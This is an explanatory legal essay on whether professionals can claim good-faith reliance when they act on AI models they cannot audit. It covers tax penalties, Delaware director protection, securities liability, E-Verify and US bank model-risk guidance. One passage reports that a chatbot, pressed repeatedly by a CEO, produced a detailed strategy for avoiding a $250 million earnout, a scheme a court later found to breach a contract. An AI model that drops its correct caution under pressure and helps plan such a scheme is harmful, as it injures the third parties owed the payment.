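# Good-Faith Reliance Defences When Professionals Must Use Models They Cannot Audit

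## What is a good-faith reliance defence?

A good-faith reliance defence is a legal rule that excuses a person who honestly and reasonably acted on information from another source that turned out to be wrong. American law gives such defences to taxpayers, employers and company directors, among others, and most of them were developed for reliance on human advisers and paper records. Doctors, lawyers, engineers, actuaries and bankers now also act on the outputs of software models. They often have to use these models and often cannot examine them, yet the law still holds them responsible for their own judgment.

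Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong and the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol whenever the system flagged a patient, and Beebe needed a physician's approval to deviate from it. A nurse in that position can examine the patient but not the algorithm, so she cannot check whether it accounted for the leukaemia.

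Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a similar dispute that went further at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A charge nurse, acting on a sepsis alert, told the nurse Adam Hart to give an elderly woman intravenous fluids. Hart refused because he had seen a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. Hart would have had to explain why he ignored the catheter if he had given the fluids and they had killed her, or why he ignored the alert if he had refused and she had died of untreated sepsis.

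The American Medical Association wants others to bear more of this burden. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the association's November 2026 brief assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations. This is a professional body's proposal, whereas existing law starts from the individual.

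### Negligence, discipline and penalties

Negligence is carelessness that injures someone to whom the careless person owed a duty of care. The injured person must prove the duty, a failure to take reasonable care, and a loss that the failure caused. Professionals take reasonable care when they meet the standard of care, which is the level of skill and caution that the law expects of a competent member of their profession.

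In medicine, American courts traditionally set the standard of care by custom, meaning what doctors ordinarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics whose summaries of the law many courts follow, moved away from custom. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson, King and colleagues, 2025) describes the new standard as the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians would regard as competent in comparable circumstances. Juries may sometimes find that customary practice itself falls short. Custom still informs the standard but does not determine it, according to UNLV School of Law's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. Each state decides whether to adopt the change. In a state that does, showing that every hospital in the region follows the same alert gives a clinician some help but is not enough to win the case.

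Professional discipline is a separate process. A licensing board can reprimand a nurse or an engineer, or suspend or revoke her licence, even if nobody was harmed. Regulatory penalties are also separate. A government agency fines a person for breaking a rule, usually without compensating any victim. For example, the US tax authority adds an accuracy-related penalty of 20 per cent to an underpayment, or 75 per cent for fraud.

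An excuse that works in one of these proceedings may not work in another. A taxpayer who escapes the 20 per cent penalty because she relied on an accountant still owes the tax. A nurse who defeats a negligence claim may still have to answer to her licensing board.

### Evidence, defence and safe harbour

In an ordinary negligence case, a professional's reliance on a report or score is evidence about whether she took reasonable care. The court weighs it with the other evidence, so she does not win merely by proving that she followed the report or score.

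A defence in the strict sense is a separate rule that frees a defendant from liability or a penalty if certain conditions are met. The defendant normally has to prove those conditions. For example, the Internal Revenue Service's *26 CFR § 1.6664–4* (2014), the regulation on tax penalties, requires the taxpayer to show reasonable cause and good faith. Officials judge both on all the facts, generally giving most weight to the taxpayer's effort to work out the right tax. Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law is a similar rule that protects directors who rely in good faith on experts' reports.

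A safe harbour protects anyone who meets its stated conditions, and courts do not ask whether a careful person would have done more. Statutory immunity bars liability altogether for a specified kind of act, but legislatures often require good faith, so the parties can still argue to some extent about whether the conduct was reasonable.

Lawyers use these labels loosely, and E-Verify is a good place to see what hangs on them. E-Verify is a US government system that compares a new employee's details with federal records. Its legislation contains several devices side by side:

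- An employer who carries out the ordinary document checks in good faith has an affirmative defence, one that the employer must prove, to a charge of knowingly hiring an unauthorised worker.
- An employer who obtains an E-Verify confirmation gains a rebuttable presumption of innocence on that charge under the programme's terms, printed with the U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality, § 1324a*. The court starts by assuming that the employer complied, and the government may bring evidence to the contrary.
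- A further provision frees participants from civil and criminal liability for anything they do in good-faith reliance on information from the system.

Susan Morse, a law professor at the University of Texas, treats E-Verify as a safe harbour, in which an employer who used the system faces no penalty even if the worker proves ineligible (University of Texas School of Law, *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All*, 2025). That is the usual result, but the government can rebut the presumption that protects the employer and can dispute its good faith. In 2025 immigration officers arrested Jon Luke Evans, a Jamaican national working as a police officer in Old Orchard Beach, Maine. The town had vetted him through E-Verify, but a senior official of the Department of Homeland Security, whose own records the system searches, accused the town of "reckless reliance" on it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Employers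 have used E-Verify for years*, 2025). No court had ruled on this public accusation, but it suggests how an agency might attack a user who trusted the agency's own tool.

The term "safe harbor" is used just as loosely in state cybersecurity law. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) sorts the safe harbor statutes for companies that adopt approved security frameworks into three kinds. Only some of the statutes supply a defence, while others restrict class actions or limit damages.

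Failing to qualify for a safe harbour is not in itself a breach. Morse gives the example of a worker whom E-Verify fails to confirm but who can prove her right to work with a green card. Someone who doesn't qualify has to argue her case on the facts, as she would if there were no safe harbour.

### What the person who relied must show

Courts have developed similar tests in different fields. According to The Tax Adviser, the US Tax Court looks for a competent adviser, full and accurate information, and actual reliance in good faith. In *Howard v. Shay* (1996), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, required people who manage employee benefit plans to investigate an expert's qualifications, give the expert complete information, and rely on the advice only when the circumstances justify it. Together, the tests require the person to have relied on the source, believed it honestly and reasonably,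 chosen it with care, given it full information, and encountered no red flag, meaning a fact that would have made a reasonable person doubt the source.

The defence requires actual reliance on advice, and a taxpayer named Woodsum lost because he could not show it. He had hired an experienced tax firm and given it all the necessary papers, but his return still left out income. The Tax Adviser reports that the Tax Court rejected his defence because the omission came from a mistake by the firm, not from advice on which he had relied.

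Honest belief without reasonable care also fails. In a case involving the tax program TurboTax, the U.S. Tax Court accepted that a couple had made their errors in good faith. But they had consulted neither a professional nor the official instructions, and the court rejected their misuse of the program as a defence. It acknowledged an earlier case in which a taxpayer had acted reasonably by buying software to prepare a return, so there is no general bar on relying on a program.

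The tax regulation gives an example of someone failing to choose carefully whom to rely on. A man hears from a friend, who is not a tax professional, that a nominal investment has almost eliminated the friend's tax bill. He invests without further inquiry, claims the same benefits and has no excuse when they prove false. Another case illustrates the requirement to give full information. A taxpayer named Bulakites tried to blame TurboTax for a deduction he could not document. According to The Tax Adviser, the court repeated an earlier judgment's point that such software is only as good as the information the user enters.

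The reliance defence failed in *Howard v. Shay* because the managers of an employee share plan had ignored red flags in a valuation report. In 1988 they sold the plan's shares back to the company's president for $14.40 each, although the company's net assets came to more than $83 a share. The accounting firm Arthur Young had reached the price by applying three successive discounts, and justified all three by citing the overvalued and volatile Japanese property market. One discount had risen from 40 to 60 per cent in six months without explanation. The managers asked no questions and completed the sale a day after receiving the report. The court held that they did not have to become valuation experts, but that they had to read the report, understand it and challenge whatever did not make sense.

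Judge O'Scannlain dissented, arguing that people hire experts because they cannot do the work themselves, so a manager who has picked the expert carefully and supplied the right data should be able to rely on the answer. The disagreement matters for closed software because a user who cannot see the method may never qualify for the defence if it requires an effort to understand that method, but may qualify if careful selection and good data are enough. The majority's rule may not apply that broadly, since the managers worked for the buyer and therefore carried a heavy burden of proof. In a later case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld directors' reliance on their lawyers, although the claimant said an independent investigation would have exposed a factual mistake. Haynes Boone's *Appellate Court Holds that Plan Fiduciaries May Rely on Lawyers* (2014) interprets the decision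 as imposing no duty to investigate independently.

Beebe's position does not fit the five requirements well. She did not choose the algorithm, and she did not believe the alert. If she had followed it anyway, she would have been acting under orders, which is a different excuse from reliance.

### Who requires the tool

A compulsory tool is one that a law, an employer, a payer or a dominant buyer requires a professional to use. Arizona, for example, passed a law requiring all employers to use E-Verify, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2011, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. Where federal law makes participation compulsory, an employer who fails to comply is presumed guilty rather than innocent. Complying with a legal duty can also present a professional with a score, as when some American prescribers see opioid risk scores while consulting a state prescription database.

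Employers compel professionals to use models through protocols and workplace design. A Kaiser hospital in Modesto, California, requires bedside staff to assess every alert from a central monitoring team, although the intensive care nurse Elven Mitchell told Scientific American that roughly half are false alarms. Kaiser said it tests its systems rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. She encounters at least eight kinds of AI in one shift, which she is working only because she could not find anyone able to override the scheduling system.

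A payer can compel professionals to use a program by withholding money. For instance, an insurer might reimburse a scan only if the doctor has first run the request through a specified program. A dominant buyer can do the same through contract terms. The US government may require its contractors and their subcontractors to use E-Verify, as the law firm Fisher Phillips notes, and a firm that depends on federal work can hardly refuse.

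Safe harbours can create much the same pressure without an order. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that special education would not raise an audit flag if it served no more than 8.5 per cent of their pupils. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7 to 8.6 per cent. Morse attributes the fall to administrators' wish to avoid audits.

### What the user can see

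Professionals have different degrees of access to the models they use. A professional may receive only the output, or also documentation such as a model card, in which the developer describes the training data, tests, intended uses and limits. She may be free to test the model on her own cases. Very few users can examine a model's internals.

| Access | What the user can do | What she still cannot learn |
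|---|---|---|
| Output only | Compare the score with the patient or file in front of her | How often the score is wrong, and for whom |
| Documentation | Check the intended use and the developer's reported tests | Whether the reports are accurate |
| Freedom to test | Run chosen cases, change one input at a time, count errors | How the model produces the change |
| Internals | Study the code, weights and training data | Sometimes, still, a plain reason for one particular output |

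These levels are not always cumulative, since a hospital may have a detailed manual for a model it is not free to test. AI auditors use related terms. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines "black-box" access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs, and "white-box" access as also including its weights and intermediate computations. A nurse who only receives alerts has less than black-box access, because she cannot choose the queries.

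Her employer may not have much more. A firm that deploys another company's model typically has the logs and the instructions given to the model, but not the weights or the training data, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that outside specialists evaluating the most advanced general-purpose systems rarely, if ever, received training data, internals or even basic documentation, and that their access depended on the developer's discretion.

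People can still validate a closed tool, that is, test whether it performs well enough for a particular use, by comparing its outputs with what later happened. Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model over 10,000 past admissions, 500 of which involved sepsis, and the model flags 900 patients, including 400 of the 500. Without seeing inside the model, the hospital now knows that it catches 80 per cent of cases and that about 44 per cent of its alerts are right. Later evaluations of a widely used sepsis model from the health software company Epic found it substantially less accurate than Epic had advertised. Epic says that clinical studies found better patient outcomes and that it has since released a second version.

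The hospital's figures are averages, so they may not hold for an individual patient. Leukaemia disturbs the white blood cell count, which doctors also use as a sign of infection, and a test on 10,000 admissions may have included very few leukaemia patients. A model that is accurate overall can therefore be wrong about this patient for a reason its user cannot find. Some designs reduce this problem. Scientific American describes another sepsis tool, tested in peer-reviewed research, that lists the reasons for each warning beside it. Such a list reveals much less than access to the model's internals would, but it could show a nurse that the warning rests on a blood count the nurse already knows is misleading.

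## When may a professional rely on an expert's report?

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, which gives directors one of the broadest reliance defences. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware *General Corporation Law*, a director is "fully protected" when she relies in good faith on the company's records, or on information and reports from its officers, employees or board committees. She may also rely on "any other person" if she reasonably believes the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence, and if the company took reasonable care in selecting that person.

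Until 1987, the only outside experts Section 141(e) covered were independent accountants and carefully selected appraisers. Uebler's *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* describes how an amendment that year added "any other person", which brought in lawyers and other specialists. The section still protects only members of boards and their committees, so a bank's chief risk officer who relies on a faulty credit model needs another defence.

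### How shareholders defeat a director's reliance

The Delaware Supreme Court listed the ways of defeating the defence in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about the Walt Disney Company. Disney's president, Michael Ovitz, had left after 14 months with $130 million in severance. A pay consultant, Graef Crystal, had advised on his contract, and later wrote that he wished he had made a spreadsheet showing what it would cost to fire Ovitz. The court held that shareholders who accuse a board of carelessness, and who acknowledge that an expert advised it, must allege specific facts showing at least one of the following:

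- The directors did not in fact rely on the expert.
- They did not rely in good faith.
- They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's professional competence.
- The company chose the expert carelessly, and the directors were to blame for that.
- The board overlooked something important and readily available that was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised.
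- The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

Directors who honestly relied on a well-chosen expert can therefore still lose because of an obvious omission or outright waste. The court found the shareholders' allegations insufficient, even though Crystal's missing spreadsheet might look like an obvious omission, but it let them redraft. JURIST's *Delaware high court upholds Disney severance ruling* (2006) reported that the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors after a 37-day trial and a second appeal.

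They won even though most of them had little contact with their expert. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *Of Mice and Men* (2006), the compensation committee approved the contract at a one-hour meeting with many other agenda items, after reviewing only a term sheet. Crystal was not there, and his report had gone only to the chief executive and the two committee members who negotiated the deal. Delaware holds directors liable for a careless process only if they were grossly negligent. The managers in *Howard v. Shay* faced a much stricter standard, which required them to read and challenge their valuation report.

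Delaware's rule gives less protection to directors who stand to gain personally. Adam Jerney, a former director of ICN Pharmaceuticals, and his fellow directors had voted themselves cash bonuses, and he argued that he had relied on a firm of pay consultants. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, rejected the defence and made him give up his $3 million bonus. It worried that experts hired by the directors would otherwise replace judges in deciding whether a deal was fair. Uebler objects that section 141(e) contains no exception for interested directors and that an honest director should not have to guarantee an expert's work. Expert advice can still help interested directors indirectly. In a 2026 decision that the National Law Review describes, the court applied a separate safe harbour for transactions in which directors have an interest, and cited the advice that two board committees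 had received.

### Experts named in a prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over false or misleading statements in a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus for a public sale of securities. The company has almost no defence. Its directors and the underwriters, the banks that sell the securities, can escape liability by proving that they took enough care. The care required depends on who vouched for the disputed passage.

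Suppose a mining company's prospectus contains management's description of its sales contracts and an engineer's estimate of its ore reserves. If the description of the contracts is false, a director must prove that she investigated it reasonably and then had good grounds for believing it. If the estimate is false, she only has to show that she did not believe it was false and had no reasonable ground to believe so, even if she never investigated it. The director can do less because the engineer has taken on the duty to investigate. He must have consented in writing to being named, and investors can sue him over the estimate unless he proves that he investigated it reasonably.

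A red flag removes that advantage, and the WorldCom litigation of 2004 is the best-known example. WorldCom, a telephone company, had sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001 before an accounting fraud came to light. The underwriters argued that they had relied on WorldCom's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Investors pointed out that WorldCom reported spending about 43 per cent of its revenue to use other companies' lines, whereas its closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint, spent about 47 and 53 per cent. Judge Denise Cote held that a jury could treat the gap as a red flag. In her view, information was a red flag if it would make a reasonable person lose confidence in the figures, even if it did not point to fraud or a failed audit.

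The underwriters also had letters from Andersen giving limited assurance about the unaudited quarterly accounts. Cote ruled that the letters did not make the quarterly figures an expert's part of the prospectus, so the underwriters had to have investigated those figures themselves. J.P. Morgan settled for $2 billion in March 2005, shortly before trial.

WorldCom's competitors published their costs, so outsiders could see that WorldCom's were out of line without access to its books. Users of closed models can sometimes make the same kind of comparison. A lender that cannot see inside a credit model can still notice that it predicts half as many defaults as every other model on the same loans. After WorldCom, the lender would be unwise to dismiss such a gap just because it doesn't show what went wrong inside the model.

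### Tax advisers and tax software

The Tax Court's three-part test for reliance on an adviser comes from *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000): the adviser must be competent, the taxpayer must provide full and accurate information, and the taxpayer must actually rely on the advice in good faith. The doctors in that case, whose practices had deducted payments for life insurance sold as part of an employee benefit plan, failed the test because they had trusted people involved in selling the insurance. The court warned against relying on promoters, or on anyone whose conflict of interest the taxpayer knew or should have known about. A developer that vouches for its own model has a similar conflict. A professional whose only evidence of a model's competence was the developer's model card would have a weak case under this test.

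Errors blamed on tax software have led to seemingly contradictory rulings. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court made the remark about users' information that it later repeated against Bulakites, and upheld Bunney's penalty because he had not shown that his errors came from anything other than his own negligence. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the court excused the penalty. Olsen had to report income from an unfamiliar form and bought a more advanced version of his usual program to handle it. He made a data-entry mistake that left some interest off the return. The court accepted this as an isolated mistake by someone who had made a real effort. The court decided *Olsen* under a simplified procedure for small cases, so the decision is not a precedent.

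In both cases the court looked at how carefully the taxpayer had used the program. It did not treat the program as an adviser, and neither taxpayer proved that the program was faulty. A taxpayer who could prove a fault would still struggle to meet the *Neonatology* test, because the tax regulation defines advice as the communicated analysis or conclusion of "a person, other than the taxpayer". She would do better to argue reasonable cause in general, on the grounds that she picked a reputable program, answered its questions carefully and had no reason to doubt the result. That argument should be stronger if the law required her to file electronically.

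A taxpayer cannot hand over some duties, even to a human expert. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor left the filing of an estate tax return to his lawyer, who filed it about three months late. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty because meeting a deadline takes no legal expertise and differs from following advice on the law. Pramod Kumar Siva, a tax practitioner, applies this reasoning to AI in Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026). Siva argues that checking whether a cited case exists is also routine, so a tax lawyer who leaves it to a model has no excuse.

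Siva would go further and have the Treasury rule out a presumption of diligence for tax practitioners who rely on generative AI. Treasury rules presume that a practitioner was diligent if she relied on another person's work and took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. Siva argues that users prompt a model but do not supervise it. The argument is convincing for citations, which anyone can look up. It is weaker when a model applies a complicated rule to complicated facts, because that work resembles the substantive advice people may rely on under *Boyle*.

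### Auditors who use specialists

Auditors often need specialists, such as an actuary to assess a company's pension liabilities, but a specialist's reputation gives them little protection. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, requires auditors to assess a specialist's knowledge, skill and connections with the company. If the company hired the specialist, the auditor must also test the company data the specialist used and evaluate whether the methods are appropriate and the significant assumptions are reasonable. Under the international standard, ISA 620, the auditor is solely responsible for the audit opinion even when an expert's work supports it.

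These requirements are hard to meet if the specialist's figure comes from a closed model. An auditor who cannot learn the model's assumptions cannot judge directly whether they are reasonable. She may be able to compare the figure with an independent estimate of her own, but then she is relying largely on that estimate. A Delaware director could accept the same figure from the specialist without any such check if she met the conditions of section 141(e) and saw no red flag.

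### Can a model be the expert?

*AI In The C-Suite* (Mojica) reports that every case under section 141(e) up to January 2026 involved information that people produced. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided a claim that directors failed to oversee the risks of AI. The answer therefore has to come from the statute's wording, and much of the argument is about the phrase "any other person".

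There is a reasonable case for reading those words broadly. The same Delaware law requires each director to be a "natural person", so its drafters could have limited section 141(e) to human beings but did not. The Delaware Code also defines "person" to include companies, firms and associations. Directors can clearly rely on a consulting firm, and presumably on a software company that prepares a report for them.

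Software is harder to fit within the definition. The word "include" leaves the definition open to additions, but everything listed is either a person or an organisation of people that can make contracts and be sued. Directors might instead argue that a model's output is a report from its developer. That could work if the developer ran the model on the company's figures and delivered the result, but the argument is strained if the company generated the output itself under a general licence, perhaps without the developer ever seeing the figures.

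Directors could also argue that they relied on the company's records, so they need not show that a model is a "person". Section 141(e) protects reliance on records separately, without requiring expertise or careful selection, and a company can store a model's outputs among its records. A court would have good reason to resist this reading, because it would let a board turn any chatbot's answer into a protected source by saving it.

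Supporters of a broad reading have a better argument on "professional or expert competence". A director needs only a reasonable belief in the source's competence, and good test results could support that belief at least as well as a diploma. If a valuation model had come within 5 per cent of the eventual sale price in 900 of 1,000 past transactions, its user would know more about its reliability than most boards know about their bankers' reliability. Mojica replies that an AI system has no professional credentials, cannot give sworn assurances and cannot be sanctioned for misconduct. These objections concern accountability more than accuracy, but "professional" arguably covers both. The argument from test results is also much weaker for a general chatbot, because its record on one kind of question may reveal little about how well it answers another.

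The requirement to select "with reasonable care" is the easiest to satisfy. A company can compare several models, check their documentation, test them on its own past cases and record why it chose one. But it has to keep taking care after the purchase, because the developer may replace the tested version with an update. And a company that uses a model only because a regulator or dominant customer requires it has not really selected it.

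The good-faith requirement may also be hard to meet, as a dispute over a video game studio suggests. Krafton, a South Korean company, had bought the studio and owed its sellers up to $250 million more if revenue was high enough. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, found that Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, turned to ChatGPT after a colleague warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause would not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. ChatGPT's response was also that the payment would be difficult to cancel. Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million*, reports that Kim kept pressing until it produced a detailed takeover strategy. Krafton removed the studio's leaders, and the court held that it had breached the purchase agreement.

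Gioino also reports that the judge expected executives to exercise independent human judgment. But the case was a contract dispute and did not decide whether a director may rely on AI under section 141(e). Its clearest lesson concerns evidence. In *Managing AI Governance Risks as U.S. Courts Expand Scrutiny of Corporate Decision-Making* (2026), the law firm Kobre & Kim warns that courts may treat prompts as statements of intent. A director who keeps asking a model until she gets the answer she wants will leave a record that makes good-faith reliance very hard to argue.

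### Relying on the people behind the model

Directors have a simpler reply: they rely on people. If the chief risk officer presents a loss forecast to the board, the forecast is information from an officer even if a model calculated it. Section 141(e) expressly covers such information, so the board would not need to persuade a court that software is a person. The section's conditions about competence and careful selection apply to outside experts.

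Some lawyers already draft documents on this basis. In *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, Irvin, Tucker and colleagues propose a clause for the agreements under which companies cover their directors' legal costs and losses. The clause would treat a director as acting in good faith when she relies on information from officers, including information made wholly or partly with AI. It would help settle who pays but would not change the director's duties, and its drafters accept that she must still oversee the company.

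This reply is strong for directors, but it depends on what the officer did. An officer who tested the forecast against past losses and can explain where it tends to fail has added her own judgment. If she merely copied it into a slide, her name is on the report but she has added no expertise, and directors who knew that would have trouble claiming they had reasonably relied on her. Mojica raises the same problem with outside experts who use AI, asking whether directors can keep their protection when the expert's own source is a model.

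It is uncertain how much understanding courts will expect. The *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 case, requires directors of Delaware companies to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting risks and to respond to its warnings. Irvin and colleagues think a court could find that directors had completely failed to do this if their company made critical decisions with a model that neither management nor the board understood. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, disagrees, arguing in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that directors need not understand a model's internal mechanics, but must make a good-faith effort to have it validated and supervised, and must revisit their reliance on it from time to time.

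Matera's view fits the existing cases better, since *Caremark* liability requires bad faith and ignorance of a model's mathematics is not bad faith. But it does not settle what happens when a model performs poorly and nobody notices. Mojica imagines a board whose system detects only 40 per cent of illegal payments, and fears that the board would escape liability because it had a system. Under Matera's approach, the board would be at risk of liability once it learned of the missed payments and did nothing. Warning signs could include an unexplained fall in the number of alerts, or a regulator's inquiry into something the system never flagged. A board that never asked for the error rate might not see those signs, which is why Matera emphasises periodic review.

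The officer has less protection because she cannot use section 141(e). If she is accused of carelessness, she has to defend on the facts how she chose and tested the model. The developer may know more about why the model failed, but the officer presented its output to the board.

### An expert who can be questioned and sued

Reliance rules developed around experts who could explain themselves. The managers in *Howard v. Shay* could have asked Arthur Young to justify its discounts, and Disney's directors could have called Crystal into the meeting. If a dispute reaches court, lawyers can also question a human expert under oath about the data, the method and any doubts left out of the report.

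A user who is free to test a model can run it thousands of times, far more often than a human valuer would agree to be questioned. To investigate a failure, the user also needs the version that produced the disputed output. A chatbot can give reasons for its answer, but they may not describe how it reached that answer. The law firm WilmerHale's *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* notes that opaque systems make failures harder to diagnose. People who relied on such a system may be unable to tell a court whether it used bad data, misapplied a sound method or was unsuitable from the start.

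Experts also had a reason to be careful, because clients or investors could sue them. Nobody can sue a model, though it may be possible to sue its developer. Software licences, however, commonly limit or exclude the developer's liability to the customer, and an investor who lost money usually has no contract with the developer. If the law treated the model as an expert and excused the director, the investor could have nobody to recover from.

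Section 11 avoids that result by requiring a named expert to consent in writing and accept liability before others may rely without investigating. A developer could in principle do the same for a valuation its model produced. It would have to be named as the expert for that particular figure, and to defend itself against investors it would need to have investigated the figure reasonably. Few developers would want to accept that liability for a general-purpose model whose customers can feed it any data they like.

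## How do financial rules treat models that firms cannot open?

American regulators have advised banks on closed models since at least 2011. In April of that year, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted the same text.

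### What banks can ask of vendors

The 2011 guidance recognised that a bank might not see all of a vendor's code. It suggested compensating with sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output moves) and benchmarking (comparing the model with others). But it also told banks to "require the vendor to provide developmental evidence" about the product's components, design and intended use, as quoted by the analytics firm RiskSpan. RiskSpan notes that banks were also to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and to plan for the vendor closing or ending support for the model.

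In 2026 the agencies went further, acknowledging that a bank may not receive the vendor's code, data or methodology. They added that the principles of model risk management still apply. They now describe it as sound practice for the bank to develop an understanding of the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, whereas they previously told the bank to require evidence from the vendor. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the new expectations for vendor models "streamlined".

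The change probably weakens banks in negotiations. Under the old text, a bank could tell a reluctant vendor that regulators expected the evidence. It can now only say that the evidence would help it follow sound practice, and threaten to buy elsewhere. It cannot credibly make that threat when a dominant buyer of mortgages requires banks to use the buyer's own underwriting software.

The agencies also ask banks to understand the data used to develop a vendor's model, which is awkward because the vendor may withhold that data. They do not resolve this problem directly, but their advice on validation gives banks some flexibility.

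### How a bank validates a closed model

Validation under SR 26-2 consists of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Suppose a bank licenses a model that predicts whether a small business will default on a loan within two years.

To assess conceptual soundness, the bank examines whether the model's design makes sense, including the main modelling choices, the assumptions, the selection of data and the tests the developer ran while building it. For example, the bank asks whether the model was trained on small or large businesses and whether the training period included a recession. This assessment requires the most cooperation from the vendor. If the vendor won't answer, the agencies accept that benchmarking, or interpretability measures that estimate how much each input affects the output, may be more practical than examining the theory behind the model.

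These substitutes have limits. If the vendor's model and the bank's own simple model disagree about restaurants, the bank knows what to investigate but not which model is right. Two vendors' models may also agree and both be wrong, because the vendors may have trained them on the same data. The agencies mention this kind of shared weakness when they advise banks to assess their models' risks together as well as one by one.

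Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the bank made 4,000 loans with an average predicted default risk of 3 per cent. It should expect about 120 defaults, but 180 borrowers default. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would seldom move the total more than about 20 from the expected figure, so the model seems to underestimate the risk. A recession could also explain the gap by pushing many borrowers into default together, so the bank would need to check whether its other models were off by as much.

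The only things the bank needs from the vendor for outcomes analysis are the saved predictions and a record of which model version produced them. But it has to wait two years for the results. It also never finds out whether the businesses it turned away would have repaid, so a model that wrongly rejects good borrowers can pass year after year.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether an approved model still performs as expected when the bank's customers, products or market conditions change. If the bank starts lending to self-employed people, for example, it can check whether their scores cluster oddly or they fall behind on their first payments. The bank mainly needs the vendor to tell it about updates. Otherwise, it could collect two years of evidence about a model that the vendor replaced after six months.

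A bank can do much of the validation of a closed model using its own data. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are competent, independent and influential enough to get the model changed. With a vendor model, these experts can usually persuade the bank to adjust the output, limit the model's use or drop it, but they can't make the vendor fix it.

### How much force the guidance has

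SR 26-2 imposes no duties on banks and contains no safe harbour for a bank that follows it in full. The agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that failure to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. The change is limited, because rules the agencies adopted in 2021 already barred examiners from treating guidance as binding law.

Under a footnote, the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices", that result from poor management of model risk. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced a final rule, issued jointly with the FDIC, redefining those practices as part of an effort to concentrate on the most significant risks. Their October 2025 proposal required actual or likely material harm to the bank's finances, or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Under a test like that, the agencies might be unable to act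 over a vendor model that wrongly turned away good customers unless its use also broke another law.

The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies expect smaller banks to manage models through their ordinary internal controls, although the guidance may be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. Smaller banks are less likely to have staff who could rebuild a vendor's model, so the banks that get lighter treatment may be the ones that understand their models least.

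A bank that buys a model from a vendor keeps its own legal duties. In September 2026 the banking agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what their providers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The agencies later extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026).

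### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes the models that banks find hardest to examine. The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, so a bank can turn to it when using a conventional one to predict loan defaults. If the bank uses a chatbot to assess the same loan applications, it has only a footnote advising it to let its own governance practices determine the controls.

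*Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned. The OCC's list of 2026 bulletins (2026) includes no such request up to 2 December.

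In the meantime, the OCC (2026) acted alone and on 4 November gave its examiners a framework for assessing "super intelligence". It took the term from a September executive order and uses it for what it previously called AI. Under the framework, a bank may classify a system by the consequences of its failure and the authority it has, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

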